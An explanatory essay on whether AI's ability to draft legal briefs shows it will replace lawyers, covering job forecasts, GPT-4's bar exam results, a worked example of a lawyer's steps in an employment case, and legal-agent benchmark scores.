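# AI-written legal briefs and the work of lawyers: what drafting ability shows about replacing professions

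## The forecast that AI will replace lawyers, and the objection to it

A legal brief is a written argument that a party to a court case files, usually through a lawyer, to persuade the court to rule its way on a question. It sets out the facts, cites the relevant statutes and earlier decisions, and argues that the facts and the law support the ruling the party wants. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write briefs that look professional. Some forecasters infer that AI will soon replace lawyers, and then the other professions that work mainly with documents.

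Law became the standard example partly because so much of it is text. In *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), Katz, Bommarito and colleagues pointed out that lawyers and judges spend many hours reading and writing contracts, statutes, memos and briefs. They added that many people who need legal help cannot afford it, so a cheap substitute would find buyers. Law also has a licensing exam with a published pass mark, which gave AI developers a ready-made test.

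The newsletter AI Snake Oil, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes legal work that generally has a clear right answer, such as searching and summarising, from work that needs reasoning or judgement. Law firms have used search software for years. Drafting briefs and other court filings belongs to the second kind of work. The newsletter argues that AI would change the profession most by succeeding at this kind of work, but that success here is also the hardest to assess, because what makes a legal argument good is open to interpretation.

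### What the forecasters said

On 26 March 2023, Goldman Sachs economists Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated that AI could automate a quarter of "current work tasks" in the US. They put the share at 44% for legal professions, second only to office and administrative support at 46%. The 44% measures exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. The economists gave no date for when this would happen, and their estimate depended on generative AI delivering what its makers promised.

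News outlets changed the meaning of Goldman's 44% estimate as they repeated it. According to the legal technology blog 3 Geeks (2023), within about two weeks Law.com had written of 44% of legal tasks, the *Observer* of 44% of legal positions, and the *New York Times* of 44% of legal work. The blog also found that the government survey data behind the estimate covered only 31 lawyers. Goldman's economists were also partly to blame. They wrote that AI was more likely to complement most jobs than to substitute for them, but headed one chart "Replacement in Legal and Administrative Fields". The chart rested on their assumption, made "for illustration", that AI replaces a job once it can do at least half of its tasks.

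Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported from a May 2025 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. It listed law among the fields at risk. Axios was paraphrasing Amodei, but he repeated the main claim in his own words in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he recalled warning that within one to five years AI "could displace half of all entry-level white collar jobs". The claim covers junior posts across all office work, and he gives no separate figure for lawyers.

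Amodei's emphasis has varied since. In May 2026 he told an audience in New York that if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job" and becomes about ten times as productive. The January essay uses the same arithmetic for the middle stage in the history of farming, when machines did most of the work and farmers did far more of what remained. Farm employment collapsed only later, when machines took over nearly everything. Beside that essay, the May remark looks less like a change of story, which is how Lichtenberg (2026) took it in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. By June, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, Amodei was warning again that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". In July Anthropic's head of economics,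 Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect on the US labour market so far.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made the forecast with the nearest deadline. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that for people who work at a computer, "either being a lawyer or an accountant" or something similar, "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, which puts the deadline between February and August 2027 (The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* gives the full sentence). Here too, the retelling went further than the forecast. Fortune (2026) told its readers that law school and MBA graduates had 18 months until they were "out of luck". Suleyman made a very strong claim about most tasks, but he did not say that the people doing them would lose their jobs.

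Two newer forecasts, from people closer to the profession, disagree about whether humans will keep supervising AI. In September, Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, reported that Richard Susskind, a British writer who has worked on law and technology for 45 years, expects most generative AI systems to "no longer require human supervision" by the early 2030s. He expects that keeping a human in the loop will more likely make the results worse. He thinks people will handle most of their own legal affairs with AI, though the finest lawyers might still find work in critical situations. Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, expects supervision to last. In November, Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reported his view that AI may lead to a smaller, better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges who oversee it.

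### The bar exam episode

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". Newspapers and law professors widely repeated the figure.

The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. It lasts twelve hours over two days and has 200 multiple-choice questions, six essays, and two longer exercises in which candidates write a document, such as a memo, using a supplied file of facts and law. The maximum score is 400, and states set their pass marks between 260 and 273. Katz and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 297. It answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against 68% for the average student. Two of the authors, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded the essays, and peers also read them. Two of the four authors worked at Casetext, a legal technology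 company.

The paper's main claim was that GPT-4 had passed. The percentile appears only in a footnote, which says that on a chart available online the score would be "approaching the 90th percentile". Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of that figure. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI had cited no source. The best match Martínez found was a chart from the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and the median score in February was about 264, compared with about 282 in July. Martínez then estimated GPT-4's percentile among first-time takers, using official data on that group and assuming that their scores follow a normal distribution.

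| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the written parts |
|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th | no estimate |
| July takers, Illinois | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

(For those who passed, the paper's text gives 48th overall and its results table 45th.)

GPT-4 still passed the bar exam, by 24 points in the state with the highest passing score. Martínez reproduced its multiple-choice score but questioned the grading of its written answers. The comparison with qualified lawyers did not hold up, least of all on writing, the part of the exam closest to a brief.

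Narayanan and Kapoor raised a more basic objection. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published soon after GPT-4's launch, argued that an exam built for people lacks construct validity when a machine takes it, because it no longer measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A person who passes the bar exam usually also has abilities that the exam doesn't test, so an employer can treat a pass as some evidence of those too. Nobody has shown that a pass indicates the same abilities in a language model. Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that "it's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day", and that the exam relies heavily on knowledge of legal rules, "precisely the thing that language models are good at".

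They also suspected that GPT-4 had seen some test questions in training, because it had solved ten out of ten older easy problems from a coding contest site and none of ten recent ones. That suspicion is weaker for the bar exam's written questions, which dated from July 2022, after GPT-4's training data ended. The validity argument is also limited, because the two longer exercises, worth a fifth of the marks, resemble a junior lawyer's work, and the graders gave GPT-4 a passing 4.2 out of 6 on them. If the exam is a poor measure of a machine's usefulness, a bad result would also have been weak evidence.

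GPT-4 has been obsolete for years and newer models are far better, so the 15th percentile ranking of its essays is no longer a reason to doubt the forecasts. The question of validity remains open, because it arises for any test that differs from a lawyer's actual work, however high the score.

### What "replace" can mean

The forecasts above use one word, or let their readers supply it, for at least four different events.

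The forecast that AI will replace lawyers can mean four things. AI could replace lawyers in a *task*, a bounded piece of work with a stated instruction, such as summarising a contract. Goldman's economists and Suleyman were talking about tasks. AI could replace *some lawyers' jobs*, if each lawyer gets through more work and firms need fewer of them. Amodei predicts this for junior staff, and Lord Sales's smaller cadre would be a version of it. AI could replace the *lawyer as provider*, if clients get what they need from a system and never hire anyone, which is most of what Susskind expects. Or it could replace the *whole occupation*, so that nobody earns a living as a lawyer. None of these forecasters quite says that, and it would be very unusual. AI Snake Oil notes that automation has eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, the elevator operator.

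AI can take over a legal task, or take a lawyer's place in serving a client, without anyone losing a job. A firm could hand all its document review to AI and keep every employee if the reviewers had other work to do. A tenant who answers an eviction notice with a chatbot's help is using AI in place of a lawyer, but if the tenant could never have afforded a lawyer, no lawyer has lost a job.

A second distinction, between output and outcome, matters as much. An output is what legal work produces, such as a brief, a contract or a memo. An outcome is what the client wants from it, such as a settled dispute or a closed deal. Susskind (2018) argues that clients want outcomes and have no special attachment to the lawyers who bring them. He had once made a similar point about medicine, opening a talk to two thousand neurosurgeons by telling them that patients want health, not neurosurgeons.

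Both sides can use the distinction between outputs and outcomes. A sceptic can say that a brief is only an output, and that a client with an excellent brief may still lose the case or may have needed a settlement instead. Susskind answers that clients may reach the outcome without a brief or courtroom speech. His example is the online court, where the parties submit evidence and arguments electronically and a human judge decides, so no machine has to learn to give a closing speech. He concedes that clients may not know what they need, and that a new system may depend on parts of the old one to keep working.

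### The case for the forecast

A careful forecaster argues from a trend and treats a good brief as one point on it, without claiming that the brief proves much by itself.

Amodei writes that in two years AI models went from barely completing a single line of code to writing all or nearly all of the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. If legal work follows a similar path, a list of what AI can't do this year is little help in judging a forecast that runs to 2030. He also argues that AI's breadth makes it harder for people who lose their jobs to find other work. Workers displaced by farm machinery could move to factories because the machines did only a narrow range of things. AI covers the general abilities that entry-level law, finance and consulting share, so a junior lawyer who loses a post can't easily move into one of the other fields. It would also be good at many of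 the new jobs that would normally appear. He thinks AI matches lower levels of ability before higher ones, which puts beginners at risk first.

Employment can also fall before AI is able to do the whole of anyone's job. Axios describes employers who stop creating new jobs and stop replacing people who leave. A law firm that hired fewer trainees each year would shrink without dismissing anyone.

Susskind also replies to the lawyers who tell him that a machine can never exercise judgement. He says judgement is the human way of handling uncertainty, and asking whether AI has it is like asking whether submarines can swim. For him, the important question is whether machines can handle uncertainty, and he is sure they can.

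The case for the forecast that AI will replace lawyers depends heavily on extrapolation. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but lawyers have no such test for a brief, so AI's progress in programming may be a poor guide to its progress in law. That is a reason to doubt the forecast's timing, and perhaps more than its timing, but it doesn't show that the trend will stop.

### The objection in premises

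Lawyers usually base the objection on responsibility. Jay Harrington made a typical version of the argument on LexBlog in March 2026. He runs a marketing agency for law firms, so he has an interest in their survival, much as Amodei and Suleyman have an interest in AI. Harrington grants that AI will make legal analysis abundant, but argues that "judgment without accountability is just an opinion" and that clients pay for someone who will answer for the advice when things go wrong.

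A fuller version, with the steps separated, runs as follows.

1. A brief is one output of a matter, which is everything a lawyer does for one client on one problem. Much of what decides the outcome happens before anyone starts writing or after the court has the document.
2. AI systems that write good documents do not yet complete whole legal assignments reliably.
3. The rest of the work needs professional judgement, which lawyers gain through practice and cannot fully put into words, so a system that learns from text does not acquire it.
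4. AI work contains errors, including citations to cases that don't exist, and finding them takes enough of a competent person's time to use up much of the saving.
5. Courts and clients need a licensed person who answers for the work, and an AI system cannot hold a licence or bear a penalty.
6. Where AI does make lawyers faster, legal services get cheaper, and people may buy so much more of them that the number of lawyers does not fall.

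AI's ability to write a professional-looking brief is weak evidence that it will soon replace many lawyers' jobs, lawyers as the providers of legal services, or the whole occupation.

*Extension:* other professions resemble law in these respects, so the inference from a good document to a vanished profession fails for them too.

The conclusion is only about what drafting ability shows, so AI may still replace lawyers for reasons that have little to do with briefs. The premises also differ in how long they are likely to hold. The claims about whole assignments and errors are based on measurements, and a better model can overturn them within months. The claim about judgement, if true, should hold for much longer. Legislatures and courts can change the licensing rules.

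They also protect different things. The need for an accountable person keeps a lawyer in the transaction, but it doesn't determine how many lawyers there will be. One licensed lawyer could sign work that ten used to write and still satisfy every court rule. The result would be much like Lord Sales's small cadre of supervisors, and Amodei could still be right about the junior jobs.

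## What a lawyer does before and after the brief is written

Ana Novak, an invented client, is a maintenance technician at a packaging plant in the United States. She tells her shift supervisor that someone has bypassed the safety switch on a cutting machine, so the blades keep turning when the guard is open. Nineteen days later the plant fires her, citing lateness. She hires a lawyer, who opens a lawsuit by filing a complaint. The employer responds with a motion to dismiss, asking the judge to throw the case out at the start on the ground that Novak has no legal claim even if every fact in the complaint is true. The brief is the written argument her lawyer files against that motion.

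Between Novak's first phone call and a result, the lawyer goes through about thirteen steps. The steps overlap, and the lawyer repeats some of them.

| Step | What Novak's lawyer needs to know | Where that information is |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interview | What happened, including what Novak hasn't thought to mention | Mostly her memory |
| 2. Conflict check | Whether his firm has acted for the employer or its parent company | The firm's records, sometimes a colleague's memory |
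| 3. Facts and documents | Who knew about her report, and how the plant treated other latecomers | The employer's logs, emails and time sheets; coworkers' memories |
| 4. Claims and court | Which laws protect her, and which court suits her | Statutes and decisions; local knowledge of judges and juries |
| 5. Deadlines | The time limits, and the day each began to run | Statutes and court rules; a letter or a remembered conversation |
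| 6. Cost and settlement advice | What the case is worth, and what she can afford and would accept | Past awards; the rest only Novak knows |
| 7. Leaving things out | Which true facts and possible claims would hurt her | The case file, plus a guess at the employer's reaction |
| 8. Drafting | The facts, the law and the employer's argument | Almost all in documents |
| 9. Checking citations | Whether each case exists and supports the point | Documents |
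| 10. Signing and filing | The court's rules, and whether he can stand behind the contents | Court rules; his own knowledge of the case |
| 11. Oral argument | What troubles the judge | Often nowhere until the hearing |
| 12. Negotiation | The most the employer would pay | The employer knows and keeps it private |
| 13. Result | Whether the ruling or settlement gives Novak what she wanted | The ruling or agreement; Novak's own view |

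By the time the lawyer starts drafting, nearly everything he needs is written down, much of it by him during the earlier steps.

### Before the brief

Novak talks for forty minutes, mostly about how unfair her supervisor was. She doesn't mention that she called the state's workplace safety agency and left a message on the evening she found the fault. She told her supervisor about the fault the next morning. Nobody from the agency called back, so she thinks the call doesn't count. But the call may decide the case, because states differ on whether the law protects a worker who complains only to a boss.

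Some clients now consult a chatbot before they hire a lawyer. A European lawyer quoted in *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) described one such client, who gave the firm his ChatGPT prompt and the answer along with his documents.

In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could interview a client. They took 461 disputes from Chinese and US court records and had a language model play the client, who knew only their own side. Each of 26 AI models could question this client for up to ten turns before writing a legal memo. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, picked up 84% of the listed facts but asked only 58% of the follow-up questions that legal experts considered necessary, and it scored 56% for legal reasoning. Clients who were deferential or reluctant to talk lowered the models' performance much more than clients who argued back did. The leaderboard includes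 no human lawyers, so it doesn't show how a busy attorney would do with the same ten turns.

People also leave out more than they realise. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 16 students the facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes, then had them write to a legal assistant from memory. The eight law students conveyed 86.6% of the key details, and the other eight conveyed 68.1%. In a separate test, the researchers gave three leading models incomplete accounts. In at most 7.3% of cases, the models told the user that something essential was missing, and in 34% to 41% they went straight to predicting the verdict.

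Better instructions help only partly. Zhang, Li and colleagues told newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, to ask for missing details before giving a view. When the instructions required them to ask something, Claude Opus 5 asked at least one useful question in 74% of cases. Averaged across the models, verdict predictions were still about 24% worse than when the models had the full story. Both studies used simulated clients, who may be easier or harder to question than Novak.

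The conflict check is short. The lawyer can't sue a company that his own firm represents, so he searches the firm's records for the employer and its parent. Database software has long handled this search, and an AI tool can help trace which companies own which. Neither will show that a colleague had lunch with someone from the parent company last week and hopes to win its business.

AI already helps a great deal with finding facts, provided there is a file to search. Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, reported that software for sorting documents in lawsuits already found more of the relevant ones than human lawyers did, with fewer false hits. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) describes the same need to sort through large files among public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer. One defender interviewed had received twelve hours of video from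 prosecutors, perhaps ten of which had nothing to do with the crime. Another had a case with more than a hundred thousand records. Three of those interviewed said their offices already used commercial AI tools for this kind of work.

Novak's lawyer has little to search. The maintenance log and the supervisor's emails are on the employer's servers, and he usually can't get them unless the case survives the motion to dismiss. For now he has Novak's phone, her dismissal letter, and a coworker who saw the bypassed switch and fears for his own job. The employer's lawyers have the documents but may not be free to use AI on them, since clients can restrict its use on their matters (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026, *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*).

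The choice of claims depends on the deadlines. Federal safety law gives a dismissed worker 30 days from learning of the decision to complain to the Labor Department. Novak waited six weeks, so she has probably missed that deadline, and her lawyer sues under state law. A chatbot can list the possible claims and their deadlines within seconds. To apply the deadlines, it needs the date Novak was told she had lost her job, which may be earlier than the date on the letter.

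He files in state court, where he knows the judges. The employer is based in another state and uses its right to move the case to federal court. Software can help with choices like this too. In 2017 Remus and Levy wrote that statistical models built from a judge's past decisions were often more accurate than human predictions, though juries were much harder to predict.

Then he has to advise Novak on whether the case is worth pursuing. AI can produce a budget and a range of likely awards. But Novak starts a new job next month, can't take many days off, and wants a clean reference more than she wants money. None of that will be in the file unless someone asks her, and it could make a modest early settlement better for her than a larger award in two years.

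Advice about cost also limits what a lawyer files. In Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, a lawyer who defends companies says that opponents using AI without a lawyer contest everything and sometimes answer her filings within an hour. Plaintiffs' lawyers, by contrast, have traditionally picked cases they could win and motions that would work. She may be biased because she is describing her own opponents, but the incentives do differ, since a lawyer spends hours on a motion that a person with a chatbot can produce with almost no effort.

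Novak's lawyer leaves out a claim for emotional distress because it could let the employer ask for her medical records. He also cuts her long account of the supervisor's favouritism, the part she cares about most. AI can suggest cuts like these when asked, but in the interview tests it tended to adopt the client's theory of the case. In a dispute over performance pay, Zhang, Shi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts and invented nothing, but scored zero on the legal issues because it built the memo around the client's belief that he had been underpaid, without first testing whether any contract or policy entitled him to the bonus.

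### The brief and what follows it

In its motion, the employer argues that state law protects only workers who report a hazard to a public agency. The lawyer calls Novak to ask whether she ever did, and learns of the voicemail for the first time. The best response now is to put off the brief and amend the complaint, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally looks only at the complaint, and a new fact in the brief would do little good. Federal rules let the lawyer amend once without permission within 21 days of receiving the motion, and he adds the voicemail.

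An AI system given only the complaint and the motion could have written an excellent brief that still lost. A capable one might also have suggested an amendment and asked about the agency, since the point appears in the motion, but it could have learned about the call only from Novak.

The employer files its motion again, now arguing that nothing connects the call to the dismissal, and this time the lawyer writes the brief. AI can do much of the work. It can find cases in which a short gap between a report and a dismissal counted as evidence, draft the argument and predict the employer's reply. In 2017, Remus and Levy put legal writing among the tasks that computers would affect least. They reasoned that one precedent can support two opposite positions, and that no set of instructions captured how to choose between them. They were wrong about drafting, because language models now routinely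 write that kind of argument.

Lawyers report using AI for much besides drafting. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) found that 70% of attorneys at law firms use it at least weekly, mainly for research, correspondence, and creating and summarising documents. According to LawSites' *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026), 54% of those who use general-purpose tools brainstorm with them, while 58% use them for letters and the same share for research. In the same survey, which Above the Law (2026) also covered, 38% of users said AI saved them one to five hours a week, and another 14% said six to ten, though these are the lawyers' own estimates rather than timed measurements. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) gave a less favourable assessment, calling AI "not an efficiency bombshell".

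Next the lawyer checks that every cited case exists and supports the point it is cited for, because AI systems still invent some cases. AI can fetch the decisions and compare them with the draft. The lawyer then signs the brief, which makes him answerable for it, and files it electronically, using software to handle the formatting.

At the hearing, the judge may ask something the brief didn't address, such as whether the supervisor who heard about the call was the person who decided to dismiss Novak. The lawyer can rehearse beforehand with a chatbot playing the judge, but at the hearing he has to answer on the spot or admit that he doesn't know yet. In *Experts agree* (Urosevic, 2025), several Canadian practitioners say that AI can't read a courtroom and react to it. This is their opinion, and they have a stake in the answer. Many federal judges also decide such motions without a hearing.

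Suppose the judge denies the motion. The brief has succeeded, but Novak has won only the right to continue her case. The employer, now facing the cost of handing over its emails, offers to talk. AI can draft offers and compare them with past settlements. Fully automated negotiation existed before chatbots. Remus and Levy described a company whose software used fixed rules to settle disputes, mostly small ones over online purchases. Novak's negotiation depends on how badly the employer wants to keep its maintenance log private, which her lawyer judges partly from how quickly the other side returns his calls. AI can also make a settled case harder to close. Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* reports that a company called Nippon has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT advised a woman with whom Nippon had already settled and interfered with that settlement.

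Novak settles for four months' pay and a neutral reference. Faster drafting might have helped her settle sooner, but the stages before and after it determine much of how long a case takes. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of cases that people bring without lawyers, found that these cases are not being resolved any faster, even though AI now helps with the writing.

### Questions that a lawyer has already cleaned up

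Most tests of legal AI begin roughly where Novak's lawyer sits down to write. Whoever wrote the test question has already put the facts in order, removed the irrelevant ones and made clear what stage the case has reached. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) call the work of turning a client's muddled account into such a question "lawyering", and applying the law to it "legal reasoning". They argue that benchmark scores are a poor guide to what AI can do for people who have no lawyer, because the scores show roughly the best a model can do and these people get something closer to its worst.

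Their argument combines earlier findings about laypeople and language models. Judges and court clerks report that self-represented litigants omit important information or bury it in a long story. In one experiment, retired judges rated claims written by laypeople below claims lawyers wrote from the same facts. Language models do worse when the important fact sits in the middle of a long text, and they often guess when a fact is missing. Lou and Shin add that progress could widen the gap. They cite Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer questions that had no answer.

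To illustrate the problem, Lou and Shin took 100 four-option multiple-choice questions in English from LEXam, a benchmark built from law school exams. They tested three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, first on clean versions of the questions and then on versions degraded in two ways.

- **Typos.** They deleted a letter, swapped two letters or substituted a neighbouring key, once every four, three or two words.
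- **Irrelevant text.** They placed 10 or 30 sentences describing beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it. In another version they put two such sentences between each sentence of the question and between the answer options.

Accuracy generally fell under both treatments, but unevenly. More typos did not always lower the score, and the same change sometimes raised one model's score and lowered another's. The ranking of the three models also changed under each treatment, so the best model on clean questions wasn't reliably the best on messy ones. Lou and Shin present the scores in charts and don't state the average loss.

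The experiment is weak evidence for a good argument. With 100 questions, a single answer moves a score by a percentage point. The models were small and are now well out of date. Multiple choice also removes most of the difficulty, because the right answer is on the page. Above all, the experiment left every legally relevant fact in place, so adding typos and background detail didn't test for a missing fact, which was Novak's problem. Lou and Shin themselves describe the results as far from definitive.

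The two interview studies test the argument better, because their models had to work from incomplete stories. Zhang, Shi and colleagues also tested, on a small scale, whether the gap is widening. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's score for legal reasoning rose from 50% to 56%, while its score for asking the necessary questions rose only from 56% to 58%, after a dip in between. That fits Lou and Shin's prediction, though three models from one company are too few to establish a trend. The results also show that developers can now measure how well a model asks questions, which means they can train for it. Lou and Shin wrote that every legal benchmark they knew of used questions prepared by lawyers, but there were already exceptions, and *DLawBench* is a large new one.

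Lou and Shin accept that benchmark scores may be a reasonable guide when a lawyer prepares the input, which limits how far their argument applies to the forecasts. It counts against AI replacing the lawyer as provider, with Novak typing her own story into a chatbot, but it is a much weaker objection to a firm in which one lawyer interviews the clients and AI does the work of several colleagues.

### How lawyers spend their hours

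How much such a firm could save depends on how lawyers divide their time. Remus and Levy had unusually detailed data on this from invoices that law firms sent to corporate clients from 2012 to early 2015. The invoices had a code for each task, and those for 2014 alone came to $2.31 billion.

| Share of billed hours | Firms with over 1,000 lawyers | Smaller firms |
|---|---|---|
| Legal writing, such as briefs and memos | 11.4% | 17.7% |
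| Drafting documents, such as contracts and wills | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Legal research | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Legal analysis and strategy | 28.5% | 27.0% |
| Fact investigation | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| Court appearances and preparation | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| Advising, negotiating and other communication | 21.1% | 13.2% |
| Document review, due diligence and administration | 10.2% | 13.3% |

Writing, drafting and research together made up 17% of billed hours at the largest firms and 22% at the others. The research figure is certainly too low, because clients dislike paying for research and firms sometimes bill it as "analysis and strategy" or don't bill it at all. Counting all analysis and strategy as research would raise the totals to 45% and 49%, which is too high, so the true share is somewhere in between. The data also leave out lawyers who practise alone, about 40% of the profession at the time, and include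 only corporate clients, so they probably don't cover Novak's lawyer.

Newer figures are rougher but fall in the same range. McClead, Lambert and Brown (2023), who write the 3 Geeks blog, published an analysis of time entries at ten firms. Entries containing the word "draft" accounted for about 20% of fees on average, ranging from 16% to 28%. At three of the firms, entries with either "draft" or "review" made up 45% to 49% of fees. Keyword matching is crude, since it includes drafted emails and misses briefs that someone "prepared". The percentages are also shares of fees, so they give more weight to partners' more expensive time.

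Billing records also leave out a good deal of work. Thomson Reuters' *The AI driven future 2025* (2025) estimated that 46 hours of a junior associate's legal research each year, and 26 hours of drafting briefs and other litigation documents, bring in no revenue. A software company's survey, reported in the Law Society of Ireland's *Rising profits but ‘wellbeing crisis’ among lawyers* (2026), found that Irish lawyers spend nearly three hours a day on tasks they can't bill for. Both companies sell software that they say will recover lost time.

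Lawyers who say that forecasters misunderstand their work sometimes support the forecasters' case. Robert Diab, a law professor whom Urosevic interviewed, called it a gross misunderstanding to think that 80% of the work could be automated. He said that lawyers spend the vast majority of their time poring over key documents, going over two or three main precedents and carefully wording their arguments, but AI now does a version of all three tasks.

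Analysis and strategy is the task that matters most in these figures. Remus and Levy estimated that the technology of 2017 would cut lawyers' hours by 13% if every large firm adopted it at once and the amount of work stayed the same. They assumed a cut of 85% in document review, 19% in tasks such as analysis and research, and 5% in legal writing. If the cut in legal writing were also 85%, a generous assumption for today's AI, the total cut would be about 22%. If the cut in analysis and strategy were 85% too, the total would be about 41%.

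## How AI agents score on complete legal assignments

Savings as large as 41% would require AI to take an assignment from a supervising lawyer, work through the file and return something usable. Most older tests of legal AI don't measure whether it can do this. A typical example is LegalBench, a widely used set of short legal questions on which models have little room left to improve. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of how clients divide legal work between firms, report that the best score rose from about 64% in early 2023 to 89% in October 2026.

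In May 2026 Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released the Legal Agent Benchmark, which tests AI agents on whole legal assignments. An agent is an AI system that works through many steps with files and tools rather than giving one reply. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra explain in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026) that each task gives the agent a folder of client documents, some of them irrelevant, and an instruction of about fifty words, written as a partner would write to a junior lawyer. The agent must produce finished work, such as a memo.

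An AI grader then compares the work with a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria that legal experts wrote for that task. The criterion pass rate is the share of criteria the work meets. The all-pass rate, which Harvey treats as the real score, is the share of tasks on which the work meets every criterion. The public version has 1,251 tasks in 24 practice areas and 74,990 criteria, according to a Stanford student paper, *CS224R Final Writeup*. That is about 60 criteria per task.

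One public task concerns the purchase of a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions, for $458 million. Many commercial contracts have a change-of-control clause, which gives the other side a right, such as ending the contract, if the company gets a new owner. A buyer needs to know about these clauses before it pays. The agent gets a folder of eight important contracts and other documents that may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred pay plan. It has to find the clauses, assess the risk to the deal, recommend next steps and draft a memo for the deal team and the board.

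Harvey planted nine legal issues in the folder and wrote four to nine criteria for each, 57 in all. The criteria cover the facts, how serious the problem is, the money at stake and what the client should do. An easy criterion checks whether the memo reports that the "Pinnacle" licence stops being exclusive after a sale. Harder ones require the agent to add up the exposure across all the contracts, set out a single timeline of the consents the company needs, and reconcile the contracts' differing definitions of "change of control".

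This imitates a junior lawyer's document work fairly well. It leaves out most of what Novak's lawyer did before drafting, since there is no client to question. Harvey started from real matters but used software to generate large numbers of fictional documents and scenarios.

Harvey also decided what counts as good legal work while selling software to do that work. LawNext, a legal technology blog, pointed out this conflict of interest but didn't think it made the benchmark unreliable. The low scores don't make the industry look good, but they support Harvey's conclusion that firms need several AI models for different kinds of work, which could help Harvey sell its software.

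### The newest scores

Two companies that test AI models, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, run the benchmark on 120 further tasks that Harvey keeps private. On 19 November 2026, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first, with 96.3% of the criteria met and 27.1% of the tasks fully passed. The next four models, all from Meta, fully passed between 23.3% and 25.0% of the tasks. On a test of 120 tasks, chance alone can easily move a score in this range by four points, so the order of the top five means little.

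Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every criterion. A material hallucination is a statement that the client's documents don't support and that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. It met 94.4% of the criteria and fully passed 20.8% of the tasks.

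On 17 September 2026, OpenAI launched Astra for Law, a configuration of GPT-6 (Riley, *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*, 2026). Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this version of its GPT-6 Astra model would help law firms and makers of legal software with research and drafting advice. Artificial Analysis notes that it has its own legal search index. The general-purpose GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15.0% on the same test. Its score and Astra for Law's differ by seven tasks out of 120, which could be due to chance.

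Several models score much lower under Artificial Analysis than under Vals AI. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 23.8% under Vals AI but 10.0% under Artificial Analysis, and Alibaba's Qwen 4 Max scored 21.3% and 9.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored nearly the same under both, at 16.3% and 15.0%. The hallucination rule probably explains much of this difference, since OpenAI's models produced very few material hallucinations and Meta's and Alibaba's produced many more. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis also use different graders and different software around the models, which may explain some of it too.

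### What 96% of the criteria amounts to

A model can meet 96.3% of the criteria and still fail most tasks because the chances multiply. If an agent satisfies each criterion with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent of one another, it satisfies all *n* criteria with probability *p* to the power *n*. With 60 criteria per task, that gives these rates:

| Share of criteria met | Expected all-pass rate |
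|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 96.3% | 10% |
| 98% | 30% |
| 99% | 55% |
| 99.8% | 89% |

Gemini 4 Argon's all-pass rate was 27.1%, well above the 10% in the table. Its mistakes therefore aren't independent. They must be concentrated in some tasks, while others have none. An older result shows this more clearly. *Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026), published in June 2026, reports a run of all 1,251 public tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 82.8% of the criteria. If its errors were independent, it should have completed almost none of the tasks, but it completed 11.8% of them.

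The design of the rubrics is one likely reason. In the Crestview task, an agent that misses one of the nine issues can fail four to nine criteria at once. Tasks also differ in difficulty and number of criteria, which further concentrates the failures.

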